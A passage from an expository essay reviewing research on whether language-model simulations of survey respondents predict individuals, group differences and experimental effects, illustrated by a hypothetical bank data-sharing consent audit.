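| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.197 |
| Demographics | 74.6% | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 62.9% | 0.001 |

Peng and colleagues computed the correlation separately for each outcome, across the people who answered. A model that gives everyone the same answer can't do well on this measure, because it doesn't distinguish between people. The model that knew nothing about the person scored slightly above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question. A correlation of 0.2 is low, about as strong as the one between height and intelligence. But it wasn't due to chance, since the correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes.

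When the model got the full file, accuracy hardly changed, but the correlation rose by about a third. For people's feelings of lacking control, the correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 89.2% to 90.7%. The simulations became much better at identifying who felt less in control than others, but the ratings they predicted were still about as far off as before.

The simulations weren't especially accurate about the average answer to each question either. The simulated mean differed from the human mean by 0.35 standard deviations on average, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from surveying ten people. A company that needs only the average could get a better estimate by surveying a small sample of real people.

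Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the earlier answers. But the highest correlation they obtained was only 0.232, from ordinary GPT-4.1 with its randomness set to zero.

They also gave the same files to a conventional machine-learning method and trained it on other participants' answers to each new question. Even after training on 650 people, its correlation stayed below 0.29, so the files probably contained little that could predict these particular answers. GPT-4.1 did about as well as that method trained on 180 people, which is useful when nobody has asked the question yet.

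### Splitting an answer into its parts

A low correlation could mean that the simulations miss something stable about each person, or that people's answers are mostly noise, which no model could predict. Ahn and colleagues separated these possibilities using questions that the same people had answered twice. They put all answers on a scale from 0 to 100 and split the answer of person $p$ to question $i$ into

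$$z_{pi}=\bar z_i+a_p+b_{pi}+e_{pi}$$

Here $\bar z_i$ is the item mean, and $a_p$ is the person signal, a stable tendency to answer higher or lower than others across all questions. The person-by-item signal, $b_{pi}$, is the rest of the person's stable deviation from the item mean on this question. Noise, $e_{pi}$, is whatever changes from one occasion to the next.

Suppose people rate their comfort with software that reads bank statements at 50 on average, and Ruth rates hers at 20. If she usually answers 5 points below other people, and her answers to this question would average 24 if someone asked her many times, then $a_p$ is −5, $b_{pi}$ is −21 and the remaining −4 is noise. An auditor most wants to know the −21, because it reflects how Ruth feels about this kind of software in particular.

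Ahn and colleagues subtracted the item mean from both the real and the predicted answers, then squared the correlation between the deviations. This gives the share of the variation between people that the predictions account for. They applied this measure to four data sets, using the simulations the original researchers had built for each.

| Data set | Accuracy of simulations | Accuracy of item mean | Variation between people explained |
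|---|---|---|---|
| The new studies by Peng's team | 75.8% | 76.9% | 4.4% |
| Survey of 2,058 Americans | 72.7% | 75.6% | 5.3% |
| US election survey, 2016 | 75.3% | 76.6% | 10.8% |
| 210 social science experiments | 71.4% | 73.3% | 1.8% |

In all four, the item mean was more accurate than the simulations. The item mean has an advantage because it is based on real people's answers to the question, and simulations are supposed to remove the need for those answers. Still, the simulations' predictions contained some information about individuals. When Ahn and colleagues matched each participant in the new studies with someone else's predictions, the share explained fell from 4.4% to almost zero.

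The 2,058 Americans had answered 49 of the questions twice, about four weeks apart. Of the variation between people, 61.2% was stable and the rest was noise, so a perfect model could have explained 61.2% of it. The simulations explained 5.3%, so noise is not the main reason they did badly.

Nearly all the stable part was specific to the question. The person-by-item signal made up 54.8 of the 61.2 percentage points, and the person signal only 6.4. The simulations recovered about a third of the person signal but only a tenth of the person-by-item signal. The person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal.

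The simulations did far better on policy questions than on others. On ten questions about support for government policies, they recovered 13.4 of 55.7 percentage points of person-by-item signal. On 29 questions outside the policy task, they recovered 0.4 of 49.7. People's views were about equally stable on both sets. The files included party and ideology, which help a lot in predicting someone's views on policy but very little in predicting most other things. However, Ahn and colleagues caution that they can't tell whether the other files lacked the information or the model failed to use it.

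Some of the error seems to come from the model. In the survey of 2,058 Americans, a simple regression that used the same files and was fitted to other people's answers to each question explained 15.4% of the variation. That is about three times as much as the simulations explained, but still only a quarter of the stable variation.

Fine-tuning reduced recovery of the person-by-item signal in the two data sets where Ahn and colleagues could test it, from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points in the new studies and from 5.7 to 0.5 in the older survey.

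### Why the studies seem to disagree

The choice of baseline and measure explains part of the disagreement. An accuracy of 75% looks good compared with how consistently people answer on a retest, but it can be worse than simply predicting the mean answer to each item. Studies also calculate correlations differently. According to Peng and colleagues, the 2024 version of Park and colleagues' study calculated them across questions for each participant. Predicting that almost everybody agrees with one statement and disagrees with another is enough to produce a high correlation of that sort.

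But this can't be the whole explanation. The simulations of Park and colleagues beat guessing the most common answer by 13.5 percentage points, whereas those Ahn and colleagues tested did worse than the item mean. The current version of Park and colleagues' study also reports a correlation of 0.64 for questions with ordered answers, using a method that statisticians normally apply to one question at a time. If Park and colleagues applied it that way, their simulations distinguish between people far better than those in the 19 new studies do.

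A better model may account for some of the difference. Claude Opus 5.5 is newer than anything Peng and colleagues tried, and many of the figures from Ahn and colleagues come from GPT-4.1 or its smaller version, GPT-4.1-mini. Nobody in these studies ran a 2026 frontier model on the new questions, which would be the obvious test. I wouldn't expect it to close the gap, though, because results from much weaker models show that the questions and the files matter a great deal. <br>

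Kinzinger and Hartmann simulated 500 participants in the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, using three open-weights models small enough to run on a single graphics processor. They gave the models up to 766 of each person's answers and tested them on 183 others. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best average correlation, computed for each question across people, was 0.59. Without any personal information, one of the models had an accuracy of 65–66% and a correlation of zero. By comparison, the correlations for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 were below 0.25 on the questions from Peng and colleagues.

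The German result is probably so much better because of how Kinzinger and Hartmann chose the test questions. They drew the questions at random from the same survey that supplied the files, after removing near-duplicates. Many are about people's jobs, homes, income or migration history, and the file will often contain closely related facts. Only 3.8% of the test questions were about attitudes, values or personality. The amount of information also mattered. With demographics alone, the correlations were between 0.25 and 0.36, and adding questions in random order helped as much as starting with the ones that best separated people.

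The General Social Survey falls somewhere in between. Its questions cover politics, religion, family and confidence in institutions, and a person's views on these subjects tend to go together. The survey-based simulations also had the participant's other answers from the same survey. The interview-based simulations didn't have those answers, but they still closed half the gap in accuracy between guessing the most common answer and the participant's own retest. A broad interview about someone's life can therefore help predict answers to questions it wasn't designed for.

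The findings on fine-tuning fit this explanation too. Park and colleagues' model improved after training on the questions it would later answer. The fine-tuned models that lost individual information had trained on other questions or on a fairly small number of people. In the 210 social science experiments, one fine-tuned model explained 7.6% of the variation between people in studies it had trained on. In studies it hadn't trained on, it explained 0.7%, compared with 1.8% for an ordinary GPT-4o-mini.

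### A yes-or-no decision about money

Connecting a bank account is one decision about one product, so results on specific choices are more relevant to Ruth than results on general attitudes. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026) tested similar decisions, using questions from the data set of Toubia and colleagues that showed people a grocery product and its price and asked whether they would buy it. People gave the same answer 85.0% of the time when asked again in a later wave.

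Given a person's full survey record, the small model GPT-5.4-nano predicted the answer correctly 57% of the time in one wave and 56% in the other. Larger models got 59% to 61%. Deng and colleagues then had a language model identify which survey answers mattered for purchases, and settled on seven about spending restraint and taste for unusual brands. Giving GPT-5.4-nano only those answers, with instructions on how to use them, raised its accuracy to about 62–63%.

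A much simpler method, a small decision tree, did better. Deng and colleagues trained it on other people's answers about other products, and it was right 65.8% of the time. Its predictions didn't change when they swapped survey answers between respondents, so it was relying entirely on the products. Another tree, which used summary scores for restraint and brand taste, was right 68.5% of the time, compared with 65.2% when they swapped the scores. Information about the person therefore added about three percentage points. The test was small, with 30 people and 20 products, and buying juice is quite different from sharing bank records. But it is the nearest available comparison, and it suggests that a simulation given hundreds of a person's answers can still predict her choices less accurately than a rule that uses no information about her.

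We can translate the correlations into the bank example, where half the users would agree to the plain wording. If the simulations also predict agreement for half of them, and $r$ is the correlation between predicted and real decisions, the share they get right is

$$\frac{1+r}{2}$$

With the correlation of about 0.2 that Peng and colleagues found, a simulated refusal would raise the chance that Ruth would have refused from 50% to 60%, before the auditor considers that she agreed when the adviser asked. With the correlation of 0.59 from the German panel, it would raise the chance to about 80%. Which figure is more accurate depends largely on whether Ruth's file contains anything related to the offer.

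Peng and colleagues found that simulated and real answers correlated more strongly than average for outcomes about people's dealings with technology. But their simulations rated online targeting as less intrusive than the real people did, so simulated users might also agree to share their bank data more readily than real users would.

Including financial questions in a person's file should help a simulation match that person. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) simulated people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain and asked the simulations about financial risk, planning for the future and financial knowledge. Simulations given about 175 of a person's survey answers matched the real responses more closely than those given seven demographic facts, but they still gave too few extreme answers and too many correct ones.

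A bank might prefer to build the simulations from text it already has, such as customers' messages, but the evidence that this works is weak. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had four models fill in a personality questionnaire for 125 Facebook users based on their posts. The posts helped with some traits and some models, but models that had seen no posts often did just as well. GPT-4's average error on openness was only 0.50 on a five-point scale, but it was about 1.1 for the least open quarter of users and about 0.2 for the most open quarter. Giving the models more text didn't reliably reduce the error. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the other three models were small, so current models may do better. But the models did worst on unusual people, who in an audit could include users who are exceptionally wary of sharing their data.

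An auditor would learn the most by getting Ruth's answer to the plain-worded offer before she talks to the adviser. In the data from Ahn and colleagues, an earlier answer to the same question recovered almost six times as much of the person-by-item signal as the simulation did. But this works only for offers the company can describe in advance, so an auditor would still need simulations for the ones it didn't anticipate.

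## Loss of variety and errors about groups

Even simulations that predict Ruth poorly could help an auditor estimate how many users in a group would have refused, if their mistakes cancelled out. If the model wrongly predicted that ten users would agree and that ten others would refuse, the total would still be right. But simulated people often make the same mistake, so their errors may not cancel.

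Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, to simulate members of Pew's US survey panel, and compared the simulated and real answers to nearly 300 questions. Some of the differences were large. Among simulated Hispanic adults, 97% were at least somewhat likely to follow the World Cup, compared with 43% of real ones. Among simulated Republicans, 95% had a favourable view of Israel, compared with 58% of real ones. Among simulated Democrats, 86% thought billionaires were bad for the country, compared with 45% of real ones. On the World Cup and billionaires, most simulated members of the group gave an answer that fewer than half of the real members gave.

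### How simulated answers lose variety

Homogenization can affect the answers to a single question or the relationships between answers to different questions. If variance is too low, the answers to one question cluster too tightly around the average. Real users' comfort with the bank offer might range from 1 to 7, for example, while simulated users' comfort ranges only from 3 to 5. If answers are over-correlated, simulated Ruth's answer to one question predicts her answer to the next better than it should. In the extreme case, a single dimension, often political ideology, accounts for much of what the simulated people think about everything.

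Park and colleagues measured these problems on the General Social Survey, first in simulations built from demographics and then in simulations built from interviews and survey answers.

| Measure | Demographics | Interview and survey | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, as a share of the human spread | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
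| Variation along the strongest single dimension | 43% | 24% | 14% |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Spread means the standard deviation, and the correlations are absolute values. The richer files closed between 57% and 64% of each gap. The fine-tuned model did somewhat better, but none of the simulations matched the real people on any of these measures.

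Over-correlation matters when an auditor uses some simulated answers to corroborate others. Suppose simulated Ruth, when asked, also refuses to let the software read her email, track her location and see her medical bills. Four refusals from the real Ruth would be good evidence that she is reluctant to share data, but four from a simulation are weaker evidence, because the model tends to make a person's answers more consistent with one another than they really are.

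In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 47% of the questions had at least one option that no simulated person chose, which never happened with the real panel. When asked whether the US or China benefits more from their trade, 98% of simulated adults chose China, compared with 42% of real ones. Pew had simulated people individually partly because this should preserve the variation between them, according to its *Methodology* (2026).

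The simulated people also expressed too little uncertainty. In Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026), real people chose "not sure" 16% of the time on opinion questions that offered it, while simulated people chose it only 4% of the time, although their instructions said that it was realistic not to know some things. Many users who read a plainly worded bank offer would probably close the page and decide later. A simulation is likely to show some of them firmly agreeing or refusing instead.

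Researchers noticed the loss of variety well before anyone built simulations from two-hour interviews. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, found it when they had ChatGPT answer opinion surveys as different personas. Newer models are not reliably better. In the data sets Ahn and colleagues analysed, answers from GPT-3, the oldest model, had 99% of the human spread on a few political questions, while answers from the later models had 49% to 63% on other material. Park and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, compressed variance very little when given only demographics, whereas the much newer Claude Opus 5.5 compressed it a lot.

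### Generic people and stereotypes

Simulated people can also resemble a generic persona more than they resemble the people they are based on. Peng and colleagues tested for this by running the model with no information about the person, and again with only demographics. They put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far, on average, the answers from these two runs were from those of simulations given the person's full file.

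| Comparison with the full-file simulation | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Simulation with demographics only | 0.132 |
| Simulation with no information | 0.175 |
| The real person | 0.252 |

Although each simulation was given a person's answers to more than 500 questions, its answers were about twice as far from that person's as from those of a demographic simulation. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because real answers contain noise that no simulation can predict, while answers from the same model share its tendencies. Still, the result suggests that the model relied heavily on demographics.

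Park and colleagues ran similar tests with a newer model and got a more encouraging result. Their demographic simulations matched a generic simulation's answers 75% of the time and the participant's answers 61% of the time. Simulations that used interviews and survey answers matched the generic simulation's answers 64% of the time and the participant's 73% of the time. Participants matched their own earlier answers 80% of the time.

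Park and colleagues tested for stereotyping by comparing each simulation's answers with the participant's and with those of a second simulation given only the participant's age, gender, race, ideology and party. Simulations based on a paragraph the participant had written matched the second simulation 15.6 percentage points more often than they matched the participant. Those based on interviews and surveys matched the participant more often, but only by 3.6 points. If people of Ruth's age and politics tend to be cautious with financial data, her simulation might refuse for that reason, even though she has happily shared such data for years.

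Peng and colleagues describe five distortions in all. The table compares their findings with those for the interview-and-survey simulations that Park and colleagues built.

| Distortion | Peng and colleagues | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Too little individuality | Closer to a generic persona than to the person | Closer to the person |
| Stereotyping | Closer to a demographic simulation than to the person | Slightly closer to the person |
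| Uneven accuracy | Better for educated, richer and politically moderate people | Gaps by education and income no larger than on the retest |
| Ideological bias | Too favourable to technology and too trusting of people | Almost no partisan lean |
| Excess rationality | Near-perfect knowledge and more strategic choices | No improvement in games played for money |

Richer self-reports therefore reversed the lack of individuality and the stereotyping, and reduced the unevenness. They can't explain all of the improvement, though, because Peng and colleagues also used long files, but with an older model and less closely related questions.

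Park and colleagues tested for an ideological lean towards liberal or conservative answers and found very little, even in their demographic simulations. Peng and colleagues found a less partisan bias. Their simulated people were more accepting of algorithms in hiring, more inclined to believe that others are fair and trustworthy, and more willing to pay taxes for healthcare. An audit using simulated customers this trusting would find too few agreements that depended on the adviser's influence.

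Excess rationality was the most persistent problem. In the economic games, the simulations' average choices stayed too close to those that would earn a player the most money. Fine-tuning made the simulations too generous instead, and the model then gave the same answer for nearly everyone it simulated.

### More variety without better individuals

A builder can restore variety without learning anything about individual users. In the bank example, half the users would refuse the plain wording. Flipping a coin for each simulated user would therefore reproduce the real split almost perfectly, but the auditor still wouldn't know whether Ruth would refuse.

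Ahn and colleagues found a milder version of this in the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 from the 19 new studies. Fine-tuning on people's earlier survey answers raised the spread of the model's predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but it made the predictions worse in two ways that checking only the spread would miss. The person-by-item signal the model recovered fell by more than half, and the mean gap between simulated and real item means rose from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale.

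Wider answers can easily be worse guesses. Suppose the simulations get the average answer right, and measure all distances in units of the human standard deviation. If $r$ is the correlation between simulated and real answers and $s$ is the spread of the simulated ones, the average squared error is

$$1+s^2-2rs$$

The error is smallest when $s=r$. If a file reveals little about someone, the best guess is close to the average, so good guesses vary much less than real answers do. With a correlation of 0.2, about what Peng and colleagues found, the error is 0.96 when the spread is 0.2, 1.14 when it is 0.63, and 1.49 when it is 0.93. The last is far worse than the error of 1 from guessing the average for everyone. If the spread grew from 0.63 to 0.93, the correlation would have to rise from 0.2 to 0.39 to keep the error at 1.14.

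Fine-tuning can improve both the spread of answers and the individual predictions. It did so for Park and colleagues on the General Social Survey, where their model was trained on the questions it would later answer. But an improvement in one does not show an improvement in the other. Low correlations between questions can also be misleading. The simulations that Park and colleagues built from paragraphs written by participants had the weakest correlations, and the closest to the human level, but only because their answers were noisy.

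### Which groups the simulations get wrong

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, argue that language models are likely to misportray groups, by giving their members views they don't hold, and to flatten them, by ignoring the differences among members. They found both problems in four models, using studies with 3,200 participants across 16 demographic identities. Most text online doesn't reveal who wrote it, so a model told to answer as a member of a group may draw on what outsiders have written about that group. Wang and colleagues also warn that naming an identity in the prompt can essentialise it, which means treating someone's race or gender as though it determined what she thinks.

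Files that contain more than a person's identity reduce these errors to some extent. For each way of grouping their participants, Park and colleagues measured the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the groups that the simulations predicted best and worst.

| Groups divided by | Demographics | Interview and survey | Participants' own retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 7.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
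| Education | 6.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

Some groups answer less consistently than others, so we can't expect a simulation to predict every group equally well. When simulations were built from interviews and surveys, the differences in accuracy between groups were no larger than the differences in how consistently the groups themselves answered.

The other results were less consistent. The gap by race ranged from 1.8 to 3.6 points depending on the file, and was larger for simulations built from interviews alone than for those built from demographics. The gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points when the simulations had interviews and surveys. The gap by gender never exceeded 0.8 points.

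A model can be equally accurate for two groups and still treat them unfairly. It could be wrong about 20% of people in each, but always by predicting that members of one group would refuse and members of the other would agree. Pew's simulations missed the real percentages by an average of 12.4 points for all adults, but by 16.1 for Republicans and 13.6 for Democrats. The average for all adults was lower because some errors in the two parties ran in opposite directions and partly cancelled out. The error was also larger for Black adults (15.1 points) than for White adults (12.5), although smaller samples may explain part of that difference.

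All of the evidence above comes from the United States, but simulations can also stereotype people by country. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title by testing simulated respondents against the European Social Survey, which covers many countries. It also describes earlier work in which models' default answers came closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the model which country to represent helped in most cases but didn't remove the error. An auditor working in Portugal would therefore need to check that the simulated users aren't all repeating the same assumption about the Portuguese.

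Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, found the opposite error, where models miss real group differences. He gave Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 the national result for a survey question and asked them to predict the result for one group, such as an age band. In 382 cases, the group differed from the national result by too much to be sampling noise. The models predicted no difference in 14% to 20% of these cases. When they did predict a difference, they got its direction right 87–88% of the time. Imam founded the company behind a competing model, which did about equally well on this test.

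When language models predict a group's overall result from the national one, they can make group differences too small as well as too large. This task is easier than simulating the group's members one by one, but the same errors can occur there, so an auditor can't correct for stereotyping simply by shrinking every difference the simulations produce.

### When a whole group gives one answer

Suppose the bank's customers include 500 trusting users and 500 wary ones, with the same agreement rates as before. With the adviser, 450 trusting users and 250 wary users agree. Under the plain wording, 400 trusting users and 100 wary users would agree. Suppose also that the simulations exaggerate the difference between the groups, so that every simulated trusting user accepts the plain-worded offer and every simulated wary user refuses it.

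| | Trusting | Wary | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the adviser | 450 | 250 | 700 |
| Dependent agreements, from the holdout bounds | 50–100 | 150–250 | 200–350 |
| Dependent agreements, according to the simulations | 0 | 250 | 250 |

The audit classifies every trusting user's agreement as independent of the adviser's influence and every wary user's agreement as dependent on it. This is wrong for at least 50 trusting users, whose agreement did depend on the adviser's influence, and may be wrong for as many as 100 wary users.

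The simulations are wrong about both groups, but the errors offset each other, so the auditor would not notice them from the overall figures. Half of all simulated users accept the plain wording, exactly as in the holdout. The audit's total of 250 dependent agreements out of 700, or 35.7%, is also well within the range of 28.6% to 50% that the real data allow.

Unanimous answers also mean that small changes in real behaviour can greatly change the audit's result. Suppose 55% of a group would refuse the plain wording, and the model gives every member the group's more common answer. All the simulated members refuse, so the audit counts every agreement in the group as dependent. If a small change to the plain wording lowers the real refusal rate to 45%, all the simulated members agree, and the share of agreements counted as dependent falls from 100% to zero.

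Switching models might have a similar effect. When Pew compared two models on some of its questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 made the public look more extreme than it was, and Claude Opus 4.6 made it look more moderate.

An auditor can avoid some of this by recording each simulated user's probability of agreeing instead of a single answer. If the model correctly gives trusting users an 80% chance of accepting the plain wording and wary users a 20% chance, the audit counts 90 dependent agreements among the trusting users and 200 among the wary ones. That is 41% of all agreements, assuming a person's two answers are independent. The audit no longer treats every trusting user who agreed as unaffected by persuasion, or every wary user who agreed as persuaded. The method works only if the model's probabilities are accurate, and a model that gives the same answer on every run will produce probabilities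 of 0 or 1.

Comparing simulated and real users within each group would quickly expose simulations in which every wary user refuses. If 20% of real wary users accept the plain wording, the chance that none of 25 wary users in the holdout would accept it is $0.8^{25}$, or about 0.4%. However, the auditor has to know which groups to compare. If the simulations exaggerate differences between religious and non-religious users, but the auditor has divided users only by age and income, the errors may cancel out within every group the auditor checks.

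## Whether simulated people react to changed wording as real people do

An auditor finds the agreements that depended on the adviser by comparing simulated answers with the adviser and under the plain wording. Small errors in each condition can add up to a large error in the comparison. Suppose real agreement is 70% with the adviser and 50% under the plain wording, but the simulations put it at 65% and 55%. Each simulated figure is off by only five points, but the adviser's average effect comes out as 10 percentage points, half the real effect of 20.

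### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether simulations that give more realistic answers also estimate effects more accurately. They used a climate experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Each participant either received one of 11 interventions, such as reading about the scientific consensus or writing a letter to future generations, or went straight to the questions. The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, which was measured by how many trees (up to eight) participants earned by working on a task.

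Li and Ji simulated every participant with each of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The prompt gave the person's age, education, household possessions, politics and estimate of the scientific consensus, along with the text of any intervention the real participant had received. They also used two ordinary regressions to predict the same outcomes from the same kind of information. The table gives average errors on a scale from 0 to 100.

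| Method | Error in individual answers | Error in effects |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, basic prompt | 24.3–26.1 | 8.7–9.4 |
| Regressions | 23.0–23.7 | 4.3–4.4 |

The models were 7% worse than the regressions at predicting individual answers, but their errors in predicting effects were 2.1 times as large. An error of 9 points would be nearly half of the adviser's effect in the bank example.

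The regressions had an important advantage because Li and Ji fitted them separately to real participants in each condition, which an auditor without a holdout couldn't do. Some of the error in every row also comes from chance differences between the real participants used as the benchmark, since each of the 12 conditions had on average only about 80 people in each of the 62 countries.

More worryingly, choosing the prompt that best predicts individual answers can make the simulated effects of an intervention less accurate. Li and Ji looked for the prompts that best predicted the answers of 5,093 people from the control group, who had received no intervention. The best prompt gave the model the answers of six similar people. It reduced the error in individual answers to between 22.8 and 25.0 for all three models, but it made the effects less accurate in eight of the nine combinations of model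 and outcome. Claude's error in estimating effects on action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. This happened even though the six people had been in the same condition as the person being simulated, so the prompts for people who received the intervention included real reactions to it.

Another prompt told the model to work out the person's values and sense of obligation before answering. It reduced the error about effects in eight of the nine combinations, to between 5.4 and 5.8 points overall, but didn't consistently improve individual answers. A builder who judged prompts by individual answers would probably have rejected it. Across all the prompt changes, larger improvements in individual answers tended to go with larger increases in the error about effects (correlation −0.52).

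This can happen because most of the variation in people's answers comes from differences between people, not from the intervention. A prompt can improve predictions by better distinguishing climate sceptics from activists, yet be no better at predicting how a letter to future generations affects either group. Checking predictions in only one condition doesn't reveal this problem.

Realism also did not reliably predict which countries the models got right. Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10, although noise in the benchmark would lower the measured correlation. Li and Ji also found no consistent relationship in two further climate experiments with 20,785 participants.

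Effects on action were especially hard to predict. Belief and action correlated at only 0.11 among real participants, since many people who worry about the climate don't do much about it. In GPT-4o-mini's simulations, the correlation was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 with the prompt about values, although the model answered the two sets of questions separately. When Li and Ji reversed the arguments in three of the interventions, the model's estimates for belief and policy support moved in the expected direction, but its estimates for action didn't do so consistently. Telling the model that behaviour usually changes less than attitudes sometimes helped and sometimes made the estimates for action worse.

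Connecting a bank account is also an action. If the adviser's pitch makes simulated Ruth feel better about sharing data, she will probably also agree to share it, whereas a real user might find the pitch convincing and never get round to connecting the account.

Li and Ji acknowledge that they used lightweight models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and didn't fine-tune them. Both models date from 2024, so these error sizes may not apply to current frontier models.

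### Which effects are large, and how large

The best evidence for simulated experiments comes from Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative US samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate people's responses to the materials in each condition and took the difference between conditions as the predicted effect. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, about as strongly as the pooled forecasts of human judges did. A 2024 working paper on the project, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects.

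Memory of published results doesn't seem to explain the correlation, which remained high for studies that hadn't been published when GPT-4's training data ended.

But the predicted effects were systematically too large. According to *Der berechenbare Mensch*, a report on the study in the German newspaper taz, they were about twice the real size, and human forecasters overestimated in the same way. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested predictions of 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are very large studies that test many interventions at once. The correlations were lower there, though comparable to those of expert forecasters.

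A high correlation means the model's predictions distinguish experiments with large effects from those with small ones. That could help a company pick the clearest of ten consent forms, provided the differences between the forms are big enough. But an audit needs the actual size of the effect. Suppose a simulation correctly predicts 70% agreement with the adviser but doubles the adviser's effect, from 20 points to 40. It then predicts 30% agreement under the plain wording instead of 50%, and the lower bound on the share of agreements that depended on the adviser rises from 28.6% to 57%. The auditor would conclude that most agreements depended on the adviser, which the real holdout doesn't show.

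Newer models and better files haven't removed the exaggeration. Park and colleagues, again using Claude Opus 5.5, compared simulated and real effects in the five experiments their participants took part in, which covered subjects such as how perceived intent affects blame. They measured effects with Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two conditions' averages divided by the spread of the answers.

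| Basis of the simulation | How many times too large the effects were (median) |
|---|---|
| Demographics | 8.2 |
| A paragraph the participant wrote | 5.8 |
| Survey answers | 5.5 |
| Interview | 5.2 |
| Interview and survey | 4.9 |

With interviews and surveys, the simulated and real effects had a correlation of 0.92 across the five experiments. With so few experiments, that result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.99, by the usual formula.

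Some of the inflation comes from Cohen's *d* itself, which grows when answers vary less, even if the difference between averages stays the same. On the General Social Survey, demographic simulations had 70% of the human spread. The same reduction in the experiments would multiply effects by about 1.4, far less than 8.2. Either the answers in the experiments varied much less than that, or the simulated people really overreacted to the change of condition.

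One of the five experiments had almost no effect on real participants, with a *d* of 0.04. Simulations based on demographics showed a significant effect of 0.23, and those based on survey answers showed a significant effect in the opposite direction, −0.16. Simulations that included the interview showed no significant effect, as in the human sample. Park and colleagues chose experiments with effects large enough to detect with about 1,000 people, so they have little evidence on small effects like this one. An auditor will often be testing for effects that are small or absent, since many changes to a consent form probably don't change what people decide.

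An auditor also can't fix the problem by dividing every simulated effect by a constant such as two or five, because some simulations miss real effects altogether, and division can't restore an effect that the simulation puts at zero. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) reports that the simulations Toubia and colleagues built from long survey files reproduced only about half of the effects in 11 behavioural economics experiments. A correction needs real people's answers from both conditions.

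Simulations also seem to predict average reactions better than they predict who reacts more strongly. *The AI interviewer* reports that Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one thing depends on another. The adviser's larger effect on wary users than on trusting ones is an interaction, and the auditor needs to know about it to decide whose agreements to re-examine.

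### When new wording changes the person

When a language model simulates Ruth, it fills in whatever her file leaves out about her past, using all the text it is given, including the offer. Rewording the offer can therefore change the simulated Ruth's past, while the real Ruth's past stays the same.

Gui and Toubia showed this with groceries. They told GPT-4o-mini to answer as a customer who sees a certain product at a certain price, and to state what the customer had paid for it last time. When they raised today's price, the model also gave a higher price for last time, a higher price for the competing product, and more days until the product expired. In ordinary life these things go together, because an expensive carton of juice is often in an expensive shop. But an experimenter who raises one price doesn't change what customers paid last time.

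Gui and Toubia asked 1,000 people whether they would buy 40 products at prices between zero and twice the normal price. Real people were less likely to say they would buy as the price rose, but simulated customers, implausibly, were most likely to buy at middling prices and less likely when the product was cheap, even excluding the odd case of a zero price.

The same thing could easily happen with the bank offer. Suppose Ruth's file doesn't mention whether she is used to financial apps. In the text that models learn from, people who discuss their money with an AI adviser are probably more used to such apps than average. The model may therefore portray Ruth as used to them more often when the prompt includes a conversation with the adviser. In the made-up figures below, the adviser has no effect on anyone.

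| | Plain wording | With the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which Ruth is used to financial apps | 50% | 83% |
| Agreement if she is | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement if she isn't | 20% | 20% |
| Simulated agreement overall | 50% | 70% |

The simulation reports an effect of 20 percentage points, and all of it comes from replacing one Ruth with another.

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, call this user drift. Let $x$ be the file, $u$ the facts that the file leaves out, and $a$ the condition. The simulation's answer is an average over everything that $u$ might be:

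$$P(\text{agree}\mid a,x)=\sum_u P(\text{agree}\mid a,x,u)\;P(u\mid a,x)$$

In a simulation, the last term depends on $a$. In a randomised experiment it would be $P(u\mid x)$, because conditions are assigned by chance and so carry no information about the person. Lin and colleagues conclude that a simulated experiment is closer to an observational study, in which different kinds of people end up in different conditions. The drift can create a false effect or hide a real one.

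This also qualifies Anesti and colleagues' claim that simulation lets a researcher observe the same subject in every condition, because the model may construct different people from the same profile in different conditions.

### Checking for drift

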